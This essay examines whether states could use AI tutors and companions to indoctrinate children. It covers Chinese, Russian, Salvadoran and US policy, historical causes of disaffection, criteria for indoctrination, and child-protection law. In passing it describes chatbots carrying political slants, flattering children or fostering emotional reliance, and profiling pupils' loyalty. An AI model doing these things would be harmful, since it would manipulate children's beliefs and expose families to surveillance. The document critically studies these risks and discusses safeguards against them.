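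Zhang and Duan recommend building on an existing model because it is cheaper than training one from scratch. But the result would still contain whatever the original model learned from the wider web, so a university's chatbot might give accurate answers about Tiananmen, as the Qwen models sometimes did. Zhang and Duan also say academic work on such models is at an early stage. About four months later, other writers were urging schools to take the models "deeper".

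Li Ruixuan reports that a dental school's chatbot at first gave a poor answer 100 points and a good one 38, and that its makers spent a long time correcting it. In *How Intelligent Agents Drive the Digital Transformation of Ideological Education* (2025), Mi Huaquan and Liu Yuling expect students and teachers to become dependent on the technology and emotionally distant from one another. Yuan and Huang think universities are moving from scattered trials to large-scale use, but criticize a tendency to value form over results. Because they support the policy, their criticism is more believable than the success stories.

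### Russia's weekly script

Russia's government has put more effort into patriotic teaching over the past decade, mostly through older methods. *Indoctrination in Russia* (2024) uses the V-Indoc expert ratings to track Russian schools from 1945 to 2021. From the early 2000s, Vladimir Putin wanted schools to teach patriotic values, but the first reforms had limited success. Around the annexation of Crimea in 2014, the state invested in patriotic education again and restricted free expression in class.

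Russians aged 18 to 24 in 2022 were about 10 to 16 in 2014, so most of them had several years of school under the stricter policy. The teaching may have increased their support for the war in Ukraine, but the Levada Center's polls suggest that it did not make them more supportive than their grandparents, who watch more state television.

Russia expanded patriotic education after it invaded Ukraine. Since September 2022 schools have held a weekly lesson called "Conversations about Important Things", for which the authorities supply scripts and videos. In 2023 they added a national history textbook that defends the invasion. This approach depends on teachers, who can read the script with conviction, hurry through it or show doubt. An AI tutor would remove that weakness, and the state-controlled bank Sber and the internet company Yandex, which both develop large language models, could supply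 one. It would also create new weaknesses, because pupils can ask a chatbot questions about the war that no scriptwriter planned for.

### Borrowing someone else's tutor

Most governments cannot train a leading model, so they would have to buy or borrow one. In December 2025, El Salvador and Elon Musk's xAI announced a plan to provide Grok to more than a million pupils in over 5,000 public schools within two years. The stated purpose was personalized teaching. A tutor in every public school could also be very useful to President Nayib Bukele, who has governed under emergency powers since 2022, for promoting his government's views. The announcement does not show whether Grok will be used that way.

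The arrangement also requires the government to trust xAI. A ministry can decide what the curriculum contains, but xAI controls the model and its system prompt. When Grok made unprompted remarks about South Africa in 2025, its users could not correct them.

China may become another supplier. In clause 15 of the Action Plan, the ministry promises to share education models, AI courses and chatbots with other countries in several languages. A poor country might accept a free mathematics tutor that also teaches Beijing's account of Taiwan. The ministry presents this sharing as cooperation, and the plan names no recipient.

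Wealthier states have also begun by teaching AI skills. In the 2025–26 school year, the United Arab Emirates introduced AI as a subject in public schools from kindergarten up, with lessons on data, algorithms and ethics. Like Beijing's policy, this teaches children about AI, which is different from using AI to teach them what to believe, though news reports may describe both as "AI in schools".

### American arguments over neutral machines

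In the United States, the dispute is over who may decide what counts as neutral. In January 2025 President Donald Trump signed an order called "Ending Radical Indoctrination in K-12 Schooling". It threatened to withhold federal funding from schools that taught what the administration calls gender ideology and "discriminatory equity ideology", and it promoted "patriotic education". That April another order encouraged schools to use and teach AI. In July a third required federal agencies to buy only language models that were truthful and ideologically neutral, and it cited diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of an ideology that distorts the models' answers.

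The July order covers the federal government's purchases. School districts buy their own software, and federal law bars the Education Department from controlling what they teach. But the order could affect classrooms, because a company may not want to maintain separate models for the government and for schools.

Supporters of the order can point to real evidence of bias, such as Buyl and colleagues' finding that Western models favoured advocates of equality. Critics rightly reply that a president who names one side's ideas as the bias to remove is also choosing values. Revoking the order would not produce a neutral model either, because the developer's choices would remain. However an AI history tutor is configured, someone has to decide how much time it spends on slavery.

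America has about 13,000 school districts, and they are not all controlled by the same party. A pupil in Texas and one in California may use different AI tutors at school but the same chatbot at home. Divided control of schools makes it hard for any one authority to set the values these tools teach, but a few companies could still set them by default.

Democracies can abandon a tool that people dislike. South Korea's government spent about $850 million on AI textbooks, according to ChinaTalk, and the programme collapsed after four months.

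## Which causes of disaffection could AI remove?

To prevent disaffection, a government would have to deal with whatever made people stop believing under earlier regimes. AI would help with some of those causes far more than with others. The table gives a judgment of how much it would help with each of the six causes in "Why did people raised under indoctrination stop believing?" and with outside information. It assumes that the state controls every AI system its children use, and that the tutor is about as persuasive as the chatbots in the adult experiments.

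| Cause | Likely effect of AI |
|---|---|
| Experience contradicts doctrine | Little effect on the experience, some effect on whom people blame |
| Rituals lose their meaning | Weakens it, but may turn some indifferent pupils into opponents |
| The people who pass on the doctrine do not believe it | Mostly removes it from lessons, but not from the ministry |
| Family and church teach otherwise | Weakens it, mainly by making parents afraid to talk |
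| Coercion provokes rejection | Could go either way |
| People judge the rulers by the doctrine | Makes it worse if the doctrine promises a lot |
| Outside information | Weakens it for most people, but not for officials who travel |

### Teachers and rituals

Disbelieving teachers are the easiest cause to deal with. An AI tutor would give the same lesson in every classroom, without the raised eyebrow or hurried reading that can reveal a teacher's disbelief. But people would still write its examples and rate its answers, and they might be as insincere as the East German officials who had learned what their superiors wanted to hear. The regime would then have to worry about a few hundred people at the ministry instead of several hundred thousand teachers. It could watch so few people closely, though a mistake by one of them might reach every pupil in the country.

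An AI tutor may also inspire pupils less than a sincere teacher can, because it gives up nothing when it praises the party. Pupils may admire someone who went to prison for the cause before the revolution because of that sacrifice.

Yurchak argues that Soviet political language became repetitive because officials were afraid to change a phrase. An AI tutor can write a new lesson for every pupil, with examples from the pupil's own town. But the officials responsible for the tutor would have the same fear, and their safest course would be to restrict it until it sounded like Soviet speeches.

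A livelier tutor could also create disaffection. Many Komsomol members voted for resolutions they had barely heard, and in return the state mostly left them alone. A tutor that asked each member what the resolution meant and whether they agreed would end that arrangement. Some would come to accept the official view, but others would realize, when they considered it for the first time, that they didn't believe it.

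### Curiosity about other countries

A tutor that answers most questions well gives pupils less reason to look elsewhere, and most of the Beijing students with free access to foreign news were already ignoring it. Indoctrination might also make people resist the foreign news they do see. Bishop argues in *Propagandized Adversary Populations in a War of Ideas* that 70 years of propaganda have hardened people in China and North Korea against outside information. The Beijing experiment suggests otherwise, since the students who thought most highly of the government changed their views most once they read foreign news.

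Some writers expect AI to break a regime's monopoly, not strengthen it. *Part One*, a commentary from the American think tank CEPA, argues that authoritarian governments depend on everyone hearing the same account, and that generative AI will confront them with many competing ones. It also predicted that China's rule about "core socialist values" would limit the country's progress in AI. But Chinese companies have kept producing strong models under that rule, and several of them refuse or reframe questions about Chinese politics.

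AI would probably reduce curiosity without making belief much more resistant to doubt. That may be enough to keep a pupil loyal if she spends her life in one province, but not a diplomat who spends ten years in Canada, as Yakovlev did.

### What children see for themselves

Hunger is much harder to explain away. China's famine of 1958–61 killed about 30 million people, mainly because the state took too much grain. Chen and Yang, the two economists who ran the Beijing experiment, studied the famine's effect on political trust in *Historical Traumas and the Roots of Political Distrust* (2015). They used a national survey that asked people in 2010 whether they had gone hungry and measured their political trust in 2012. They compared people who had gone hungry with people who had not, in places with and without exceptional drought.

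People who went hungry where rainfall had been normal could not easily blame the weather. Half a century later, they and their children trusted local officials less. Hunger also reduced trust in drought areas, but by a smaller amount.

Hunger did more political damage among people with little access to media, so a regime that put an AI tutor in every home might reduce that damage. People also accepted an innocent explanation when it fitted what they had seen. But the Party blamed the weather after the famine, and villagers knew whether it had rained. Going hungry mattered more than hearing about the hunger of relatives or neighbours, and a good opinion of the government's current performance did not cancel the distrust.

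Chen and Yang suggest that the distrust lasted partly because survivors married people who shared it and avoided working for the government, so they had few chances to change their minds. An AI companion could bring the state's account into such homes, which older methods could not easily reach.

State violence seems to have a similar effect to hunger. The political scientist Yuhua Wang found that people exposed to more of it during the Cultural Revolution trust their leaders less today, at every level of government. If the police take away a girl's father, an AI tutor can tell her that he was guilty, but she may not believe it because she knew him. AI could change whom people blame when the cause is distant or unclear, as with rising prices or a slow hospital, but it would have much less effect when they saw who did it.

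### Prosperity instead of persuasion

If AI made a country rich enough, nobody would go hungry, so the state would not have to explain hunger. This is a serious reply, and it does not depend on AI tutors. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes "rentier states", which live on oil or similar income instead of taxes and can use it to keep the army and the social elite loyal. A state that lived on AI profits might be able to use them to keep everyone loyal.

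But the same paper gives a reason to doubt that it would. Governments have invested in their citizens partly because they needed workers, taxpayers and soldiers. A state that relied on machines for all three would have less reason to be generous, even though it could easily afford to be.

Prosperity also changes what people complain about. Inglehart's postmaterialists cared more about free speech than about stable prices, and the Soviet Union's young and well educated were critical despite their material advantages. South Korea's economy was growing fast when its students turned against the government. Prosperity would probably prevent more disaffection than any tutor could, but mostly disaffection over consumer goods and medical care. People in a rich state could still turn against it because it arrested a family member.

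### Parents and punishment

An AI tutor cannot stop parents from talking to their children at home unless the parents think something is listening. Without that fear, they can do what Oleg's parents did and wait until the child is old enough to keep a secret. With it, many may say nothing, and in the transmission model silent parents help a regime as much as a more persuasive tutor does. A companion might also win over a lonely child whose parents are always at work, although no experiment has tested this. (Caplan's state orphanages would remove parents altogether, and then it would hardly matter whether the teacher was a machine.)

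Frightening parents into silence is itself coercion, so weakening one cause of disaffection could strengthen another. A regime with persuasive tutors might need to punish fewer people, and Wang's findings suggest that less violence now would mean less distrust fifty years later. But if the police arrested a mother because of something a toy recorded, her children would have a new reason to hate the regime, and every family that heard about it would have a reason to throw the toy away. A state that never acted on the recordings would avoid this, but then parents would have little reason to keep quiet.

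### Doctrine that applies to the rulers

Kuroń and Modzelewski needed to know Marx well to describe Party officials as a new ruling class. A pupil with an AI tutor could ask what Marx thought of people who live off other people's work, and then ask how the provincial governor paid for his house. The ministry could stop the tutor from answering the second question, but the pupil would already know what Marx thought.

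AI could, however, make a vaguer creed such as love of country easier to teach, because a tutor can connect it to a child's town or a grandfather's medal. AI would therefore be more useful to a nationalist government that promises little than to a communist one that promises equality.

### When the official line changes

In 1988 the Soviet Union cancelled school history exams after the authorities admitted that the textbooks contained falsehoods. A ministry could correct an AI tutor and its records overnight, but pupils would still remember what the tutor had taught them before. The better it had taught the old version, the harder that version would be to replace. The pupils' older brothers and sisters would remember it too. A regime could shift the emphasis over several years and hope that nobody noticed, but after a purge or a sudden alliance with an old enemy, it would have to change the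 story faster.

A regime could also avoid contradictions by never changing its ideology. In MacAskill's essay for Forethought, a ruler writes a constitution, builds an AGI to enforce it, and keeps copies of the original AGI to check whether later versions have drifted. The official line would then be consistent, but pupils would hear the same phrases for generations, which is how Soviet ritual lost its meaning. The regime would also be stuck with a text written without knowledge of later events. MacAskill allows that the ruler could include instructions for revising the fixed values. These would help with changes the ruler had foreseen, but perhaps not with others.

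### An economy that needs critical thinkers

Engineers and doctors have to test claims against evidence, and they may test political claims in the same way. The physicist Andrei Sakharov helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb and later became one of the country's best-known dissidents, though most of his colleagues did not become dissidents. People who are rigorous in their work can be careless about politics, and they have good reason to be if they could lose their jobs for examining political claims too closely.

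In the discussion of *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, one of its authors argues that fanatical regimes can maintain or advance their technology while wisdom, moral reflection and reason decline. The author's example is Nazi Germany, which rejected Enlightenment values but kept its railways running.

Over a longer period, education may be more dangerous to a regime. Kulveit and colleagues think investment in public education helped turn South Korea and Taiwan into democracies after two generations. In Taiwan, however, extra years of Kuomintang lessons made people less favourable to democracy, so any democratic effect of education came despite what those lessons taught.

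AI could reduce this problem, because if machines do most of the engineering, a state can train fewer engineers and choose them for loyalty. For now, it needs many capable people, including some of the most capable for its AI industry.

### Pupils who learn to pretend

In *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, the political scientist Eddie Yang describes an "authoritarian data problem": the more a state represses people, the more they hide, and the less its AI can learn from what they say. According to Crooked Timber's *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (2023), Yang tested this on censorship by using a Chinese social media company's own model to score the political sensitivity of 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to Twitter. Yang concluded that self-censorship and insincere posts can cripple such systems.

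An AI tutor would create the same problem, and might make it worse by giving marks for the approved answer. In the school of 1,000 pupils described in "What can AI tutors and companions do that older methods could not?", 50 are disaffected, and the system flags 40 of them along with 95 loyal pupils. Suppose half of those 40 learn to give the approved answers without changing their minds. The system would then flag 20 disaffected pupils and the same 95 loyal ones. The ministry would see the total fall from 135 to 115 and might think its lessons were working.

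The regime could set the system to flag more people, but that has drawbacks too. In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) describe a "calibration dilemma" in which a low threshold for suspicion catches many innocent people and provokes a backlash, while a high one misses real threats. They argue that rulers swing between the two, with China as their main example.

Loyalty is harder to fake in everyday behaviour than in an essay. A system that tracked what a teenager read at midnight and which friends she dropped might detect disaffection despite her good marks in patriotism. But each time the state acted on such evidence, other children would become more careful, so the evidence would stay honest only if the state rarely acted on it.

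Silence may eventually turn into belief, as Kuran argued, but the regime would have no reliable way of telling whether this had happened.

### The rulers' own children

Rulers often want a better education for their own children than for everyone else's. Kim Jong Un went to school in Switzerland, and Xi Jinping's daughter studied at Harvard. But rulers' children are unusually likely to hold power later, so a regime that exempted them from the AI tutor would miss the pupils whose beliefs mattered most to its survival. It would have a similar difficulty with the engineers who maintain the tutor, because whoever writes the list of things it must not say will know what is on it.

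A ruler could insist on strict lessons for the elite too, but the founders of such regimes may not have become so committed through teaching. In Econlib's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary, Part 6*, Caplan argues that revolutions select for bloodthirsty, risk-taking true believers, and that prospects are bleak until that generation has died. A reader, Alcorn, adds that a founder's son will probably be less extreme than his father. If they are right, an AI tutor would have to instill the founders' level of commitment in later generations that no revolution had selected for it.

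MacAskill's essay for Forethought describes a more drastic hypothetical solution, in which Stalin uploads his mind to a computer and fills the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. The regime would then no longer need to raise loyal successors.

### Are people hard to fool?

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are more stubborn than gullible. Anyone who believed whatever they heard would be easy to exploit, so humans evolved to compare a message with what they already believe, weigh its arguments, and ask whether the speaker is competent and means well. Mercier thinks this is why most attempts at mass persuasion fail, from medieval sermons to election leaflets. In his view, propaganda may show people how strong the state is without convincing them of anything.

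Mercier thinks that Nazi propaganda barely affected its audience. Psychiatric Times (2026) describes chatbots as a more powerful propaganda tool than anything available to Goebbels. If Mercier is right, chatbots could fit that description and still have little effect on their users.

Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review* quotes Mercier on what would persuade people: "long-established, carefully maintained trust, clearly demonstrated expertise, and sound arguments". He wrote this before ChatGPT existed, but a tutor that had helped a child with fractions, spelling and quarrels for ten years might have earned that trust and shown that expertise, and could at least make its arguments seem sound. Most of the failed persuaders he describes were talking to crowds of strangers and could not answer each person's objections.

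The review also objects that people are credulous about claims that fit what they already think. The French writer Jacques Ellul, in *Propaganda*, thought political education was meant to exploit this by giving people a coherent set of assumptions, so that later propaganda would seem logical. Suppose a tutor has taught a girl everything she knows about foreigners, history and the courts. When she hears a new claim about foreign spies, she will check it against what she knows and find that it fits. She reaches the regime's conclusion even though she is being as careful as Mercier says people are.

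Mercier could reply that nobody gets all their knowledge from a tutor. A pupil who discovers that her tutor deliberately gave her a false price for bread has a reason to doubt what it tells her about the courts, and she knows that the government runs it. The experiments partly support both sides. Conversation changed opinions more than a written message did, but most of the change faded, and eight weeks of hints had almost no effect. We can infer little from these results about years of contact, and *Reviewing the evidence on psychological manipulation by bots* calls for more research on the long-term influence of AI companions.

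MacAskill can accept all of this and still expect total control to become possible, because a ruler who could design people's preferences would not have to persuade them. An AI tutor does have to persuade its pupils, so Mercier's scepticism applies to it. That scepticism is more convincing about things a pupil can check, such as whether the shops are full, than about things she can't, such as a massacre in another city before she was born.

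### Does a regime need believers?

Caplan argues that totalitarian governments needed only a small fraction of their brutality to stay in power, and used the rest to try to turn ordinary, self-interested people into willing servants. If he is right, these rulers wanted far more belief from their subjects than they needed to keep power.

Apathy may be enough to keep a regime stable. West German television seems to have made young East Germans more content with their government by entertaining them. An AI companion that filled people's evenings with games and romance might do more for stability than one that talked about the party, and it would annoy them less.

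The third-person effect can also protect a regime, because disaffected people stay at home if they think everyone else is loyal. A chatbot could encourage this mistake by telling each user that most people their age support the government. This would be much easier than converting them, but the mistake could be corrected in an afternoon if a large crowd gathered for some other reason and people saw how many others were also disaffected. Sincere belief would give the regime some protection in that situation, because believers would be less likely to join in.

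Belief also matters because rulers depend on other people to carry out their orders. Kulveit and colleagues point out that even totalitarian states have needed humans to staff their security services, and humans can refuse. AI could reduce the need for them. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, Amodei lists four technologies that autocracies could use against their citizens: swarms of autonomous weapons, mass surveillance, strategic advice from AI, and personalized propaganda over many years, which is the only one of the four that works by changing what people believe.

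Public belief in a regime's ideology would protect it from only some of the causes that have ended totalitarian governments. *Stable totalitarianism* lists the usual causes as war, resistance and failed succession, and a loyal population would help most against resistance.

An AI tutor would therefore be most useful to a regime that still depended on soldiers and officials who might refuse its orders. That dependence could end before a generation raised with the tutor grew up. Children who started as newborns would take 18 years to be old enough for the army, and by then the regime might have replaced much of the army with machines.

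## When does teaching values with AI become indoctrination, and what limits it?

Democracies also want their schools to shape children's values. Most teach that people should settle disputes by voting and treat other races as equals, and few parents would want an AI tutor to present these as open questions. Political scientists such as Neundorf would call teaching these values indoctrination too.

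Philosophers of education use "indoctrination" to mean something wrong, but they disagree about how to recognize it. The encyclopedia entry *The Problem of the Criteria of Indoctrination* defines it as putting beliefs into a student's mind in a way that bypasses free and critical deliberation.

### Four criteria

The first criterion, content, defines indoctrination as teaching disputed doctrines, usually political or religious ones, as if they were certain. But a teacher can also indoctrinate a child with a true belief, by training the child to hold it whatever the evidence. The philosopher Harvey Siegel, whose view Lang (2009) discusses, therefore does not treat a lesson's truth as settling whether it is indoctrination.

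The second criterion for indoctrination is the teaching method, such as using threats or hiding counterarguments. This criterion is hard to apply to young children, because a three-year-old does not learn to stop hitting people by weighing reasons. In *Indoctrination*, Ranalli (2022) asks whether some indoctrination might be unavoidable. Siegel answers that adults may teach beliefs before reasons, provided they later offer the reasons and help the child judge them.

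Ivan Snook argued in 1972 for a third criterion, intention. By his definition, teachers indoctrinate if they intend pupils to believe something regardless of the evidence. He recognized difficult cases, such as a teacher who sincerely thinks a disputed doctrine is certain. Casement (1983), in *Another Look At Indoctrination*, rejects intention as a requirement and criticizes the whole debate for neglecting the learner's experience.

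The fourth criterion, the result, focuses on the learner. Eamonn Callan and Dylan Arena argued in 2009 that indoctrination makes people closed-minded, meaning they become so emotionally attached to a belief that they cannot or will not fairly consider reasons against it.

### A question about parties

Suppose a 12-year-old girl in a one-party state asks her AI tutor why the country has only one party. The tutor answers that rival parties once tore the country apart, that one party ended the fighting, and that incomes have risen since. In a democracy, a boy of the same age asks his AI tutor why his country should have several parties. The tutor answers that competition lets voters remove bad rulers peacefully.

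Both tutors have taken a side on a disputed political question, so under the content criterion we must either condemn both or argue about which doctrine is true.

The method of teaching is a more useful guide to whether it is indoctrination. Both tutors gave reasons, but the girl's tutor would mislead her if it never mentioned peaceful, prosperous countries with several parties, and the boy's would mislead him if it hid the deadlock that party competition can cause. How a tutor handles the next question is a better test. If the girl asks how people can remove a bad leader when there is only one party, her tutor can address her point or steer her away from it.

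To judge intention, we have to look at the people who built the tutor. A ministry that trained it to reach the same conclusion whatever a pupil said would fit Snook's definition, even if the tutor was courteous, cited plenty of evidence and let pupils argue the other side, as Sun Haidong's class at Nankai University did. But models also pick up slants that nobody chose. If such a slant closed the boy's mind, Snook's definition would not count it as indoctrination, which is a good reason to side with Casement.

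The result of the teaching matters most to the child but is the hardest to check. Someone would have to ask the girl at 16 to make the best case for a second political party, and see whether she could take it seriously. If she couldn't, the cause might be her parents or fear of the police rather than the tutor. Judging by the result would also excuse a ministry that tried to close her mind and failed.

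Outsiders can question the tutor and read its instructions to check method and intention before any harm is done. These checks will not end arguments about indoctrination. *The Limits of Indoctrination Talk* (Blog of the APA, 2026) questions whether neutral criteria can separate well-founded accusations of indoctrination from partisan ones. People who agree that a tutor should not hide important facts may still disagree about which facts are important.

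### Parents, the state and an open future

Parents have a strong claim to guide the girl's answer, because they know her and will live with the consequences. They also protect her from a government that wants every child to think alike. But parents can also keep a child from considering other views, and the state has a legitimate interest in whether future citizens will respect one another's rights. The state's claim is weakest on a question like the girl's, where the rulers benefit from one of the answers.

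The philosopher Joel Feinberg argued in 1980 that children have a "right to an open future". A small child can't yet use some rights, such as the right to choose a religion, so adults must protect those rights until the child grows up. One of his examples was *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), in which the US Supreme Court let Amish parents take their children out of school after eighth grade. An adult can violate such a right years before the child could use it. An AI tutor would do this if it left a child unable to consider any party but the regime's by the time she was old enough to vote.

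The usual objection is that no upbringing is neutral. Every family gives a child a first language and a set of habits, which make some lives easier to choose than others. Claudia Mills argued in 2003 that parents cannot keep every option open, and that trying to would give children a shallow taste of everything. A tutor that presented all ideologies as equally good would also be teaching a doubtful value.

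The objection defeats the demand for equal options, but not a more modest version of the right, under which adults may teach values as long as the child can still examine and reject them. This version allows the boy's tutor to favour democracy but rules out the strong claim's goal, because a tutor that guaranteed lifelong belief would have removed the child's ability to reject what it taught.

### What the Convention requires

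Existing rules deal more thoroughly with children's safety than with their political beliefs.

| Rules | Status in December 2026 | Political teaching |
|---|---|---|
| UN Convention on the Rights of the Child | Binds every UN member except the United States | Covered in general terms |
| UNICEF's guidance on AI | Voluntary | Covered only through children's general rights |
| EU bans on manipulative AI, and data protection law | In force | Covered indirectly |
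| California's SB 243 | In force | Not covered |
| California's SB 1119 | Signed, with main duties from July 2027 | Not covered |
| China's rules on human-like AI | In force since 15 July 2026 | Official values required |

Article 14 of the Convention protects a child's freedom of thought, conscience and religion, and parents' right to guide the child in a way that suits the child's growing abilities. Article 29 says the aims of education include respect for human rights, for the child's parents and for the country's national values, and preparation for "responsible life in a free society". A ministry could cite national values to defend the girl's tutor, while critics could argue that the tutor fails to prepare her for life in a free society.

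The UN committee that monitors the Convention was more specific in its general comment 25 (2021), which encouraged states to prohibit digital practices that manipulate or interfere with children's freedom of thought, and gave software that infers emotions as an example. ITU's *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence and the Rights of the Child* (2025) confirms that the comment applies to AI but calls for further guidance. The Convention binds the governments that ratified it, including North Korea (1990) and China (1992), but the comment is not binding. The committee can criticize a government but not punish it.

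UNICEF's *Guidance on AI and children* draws ten requirements for governments and companies from the Convention on the Rights of the Child, including safety, privacy and transparency. *Beyond algorithms* (Vosloo and Aptel, 2025), an article for UNICEF's research office, goes further and calls for limits on persuasive techniques aimed at young users. It warns that even unintended bias in a chatbot could undermine children's freedom of thought. It bases its case partly on an unauthorized Reddit experiment in which personalized AI replies were three to six times as persuasive as human ones. Hackenburg and colleagues found in much larger experiments that personalization added little to persuasiveness, so the case for limits is stronger if it rests on children's rights and the lack of long-term research.

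### European rules

The European Court of Human Rights set a clearer limit in *Kjeldsen* (1976), a case about compulsory sex education in Denmark. It allowed schools to teach contested subjects in an "objective, critical and pluralistic manner" but forbade the state to aim at indoctrination that disregards parents' convictions. The test combines method and intention. The court belongs to the Council of Europe, a larger body than the EU. Russia stopped being bound by the court's convention in September 2022, the month its schools began weekly patriotic lessons.

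The EU's AI Act has banned certain manipulative systems since February 2025, including those that exploit a person's age. The ban applies only if a system distorts behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. It would be hard to show that the girl's new opinion of political parties met that standard.

The Act also bans software that infers emotions in schools, with exceptions for medical and safety uses. But the ban covers only inferences from biometric data, such as faces and voices, so it would not apply to a system that judged a pupil's mood or loyalty from typed messages. Further duties, including human oversight, will apply to AI that grades pupils or steers their learning. These duties were originally due to take effect in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027.

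Data protection law may matter more. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation treats political opinions as specially protected information, which organizations may not process without an exception such as explicit consent. A school that recorded the boy's party sympathies would need such an exception, although national law can create some in the public interest.

### California's companion law

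California's first companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. SB 243 requires companies to have a protocol for preventing content about suicide, to tell users they know to be minors that they are talking to AI, and to remind those minors to take a break at least every three hours (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 1119*, 2026).

California strengthened these protections in September 2026 with SB 1119. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that the law is named after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after receiving tips from ChatGPT. The bill's text lists the harms that companies must assess: physical or financial harm, severe psychological harm, intrusions on privacy and unlawful discrimination (CalMatters, 2026). A chatbot that taught a child to despise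 one political party would not obviously cause any of these harms.

But SB 1119 restricts several features that could make an AI companion politically influential. Long-term memory must be off by default for children, with somewhat looser rules from age 16, and only a parent can change the setting. Companies must take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from claiming a special relationship with a child, encouraging emotional reliance or flattering the child excessively.

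The law also sets default limits of one hour per session and two hours per day. A user who reached the daily limit every day for 18 months would still spend about 1,095 hours with the system, slightly more than De Juan and colleagues' highest estimate of the political education an East German conscript received in the same period. The law may not cover school tutors, because it applies only to systems that can both meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship.

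### China's rules on human-like AI

China's Interim Measures combine similar protections with political requirements. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) explains that the measures apply to AI that imitates a human personality and offers ongoing emotional interaction. Companies may not provide minors with virtual partners or family members, and need a guardian's consent to offer other such services to children under 14. They must let parents see summaries of a child's use and block specific characters. Companies also may not aim to control users' psychology or make users dependent.

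The same rules forbid content that violates "socialist core values" or promotes historical nihilism, and require training data to conform to those values. A company could therefore break the rules if its companion told the girl that her country would be better off with several parties, but not if the companion praised the single party. Learning services without ongoing emotional interaction are exempt from these rules, but China's general AI rules hold them to the same values.

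Singer and Sheehan (2026) say the draft rules significantly expand Chinese regulation, from controlling content to preventing psychological harm. The final rules may even make political teaching by companions harder, since a state-approved "grandfather" who told bedtime stories about the revolution would probably count as an illegal virtual relative. But Article 6, according to City-Yuwa's Japanese translation, encourages companies to expand companion services for spreading culture and caring for children. Companies may not pass conversations to third parties unless the user agrees or the law provides otherwise, which lets the government create exceptions.

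In *Value Embedding and Procedural Defence*, Xin Yanyan (2026), a researcher at Fudan University, argues that American law treats AI as a neutral tool and intervenes only in extreme cases such as suicide, whereas China builds values into it. This comparison predates California's SB 1119, whose rules on flattery and emotional reliance go well beyond extreme cases. But California still lets companies decide an AI companion's politics, while China's government prescribes them.

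### Would the proposed safeguards work?

Saha and colleagues found that most safeguards for young AI users were only proposals. Researchers had built few and tested even fewer, and the tests often measured technical performance instead of whether children were safer. One study they cite found that the best moderation system missed about one in three risky conversations between young people and AI. Political slant is likely to be harder to detect than a threat of self-harm, because people disagree about what counts as slanted.

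An audit could start by asking a classroom model to make the best case for each side of a dispute, then swapping the names of the parties or countries to see whether the answers change. If a tutor gives a slanted answer once in 1,000 questions, an audit of 300 has a 74% chance of missing the slant (0.999³⁰⁰), and auditors would need about 3,000 for a 95% chance of catching it. A company can also change the system prompt the day after the audit. Checking real classroom conversations would catch such a change, but someone would have to store and read what children say.

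Offering several AI systems would help limit indoctrination if different developers built them, since their models have different slants. It would achieve little if one ministry had approved them all or if they shared the same underlying model. Letting families choose could also leave each child with a tutor that agrees with the parents. Having pupils put the same question to two systems and discuss why the answers differ would do more to protect their open future.

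Because personalization adds so little persuasion, limits on storing children's beliefs would mainly help prevent surveillance. Banning the storage of political remarks alone would be hard, because innocent-looking questions can also hint at a pupil's politics. It would be safer to delete whole conversations after a few weeks and keep only marks and notes on skills, such as which fractions a pupil gets wrong. The tutor could then no longer draw on personal details such as the grandfather's medal, but families would have less reason to fear it.

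Keeping human teachers in charge gives parents someone to complain to, and a good teacher may notice that a pupil has stopped questioning the tutor. But a teacher with forty pupils cannot read all their conversations every day. In a dictatorship, the teacher works for the same ministry as the people who designed the tutor, so the pupils' best protection may be a teacher who privately disagrees with the lesson.

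### Governments that write their own rules

All these safeguards depend on the government accepting limits on itself. A determined regime can appoint the auditors, license three AI tutors that teach the same politics, and exempt its security services from privacy law. China's rules show that a government can take children's emotional dependence on AI seriously and still require the AI to support its ideology.

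The safeguards are more useful in countries where courts and opposition parties still have power. An elected government that wanted to use school tutors for propaganda would have to repeal the protections in public or defend itself in court, and either would give its opponents time to object. Democracies could also ban their companies from building indoctrinating tutors for foreign governments. That might delay a state that needed outside help, but any ministry with a few engineers can download an open model and train it to give the answers the ministry wants.
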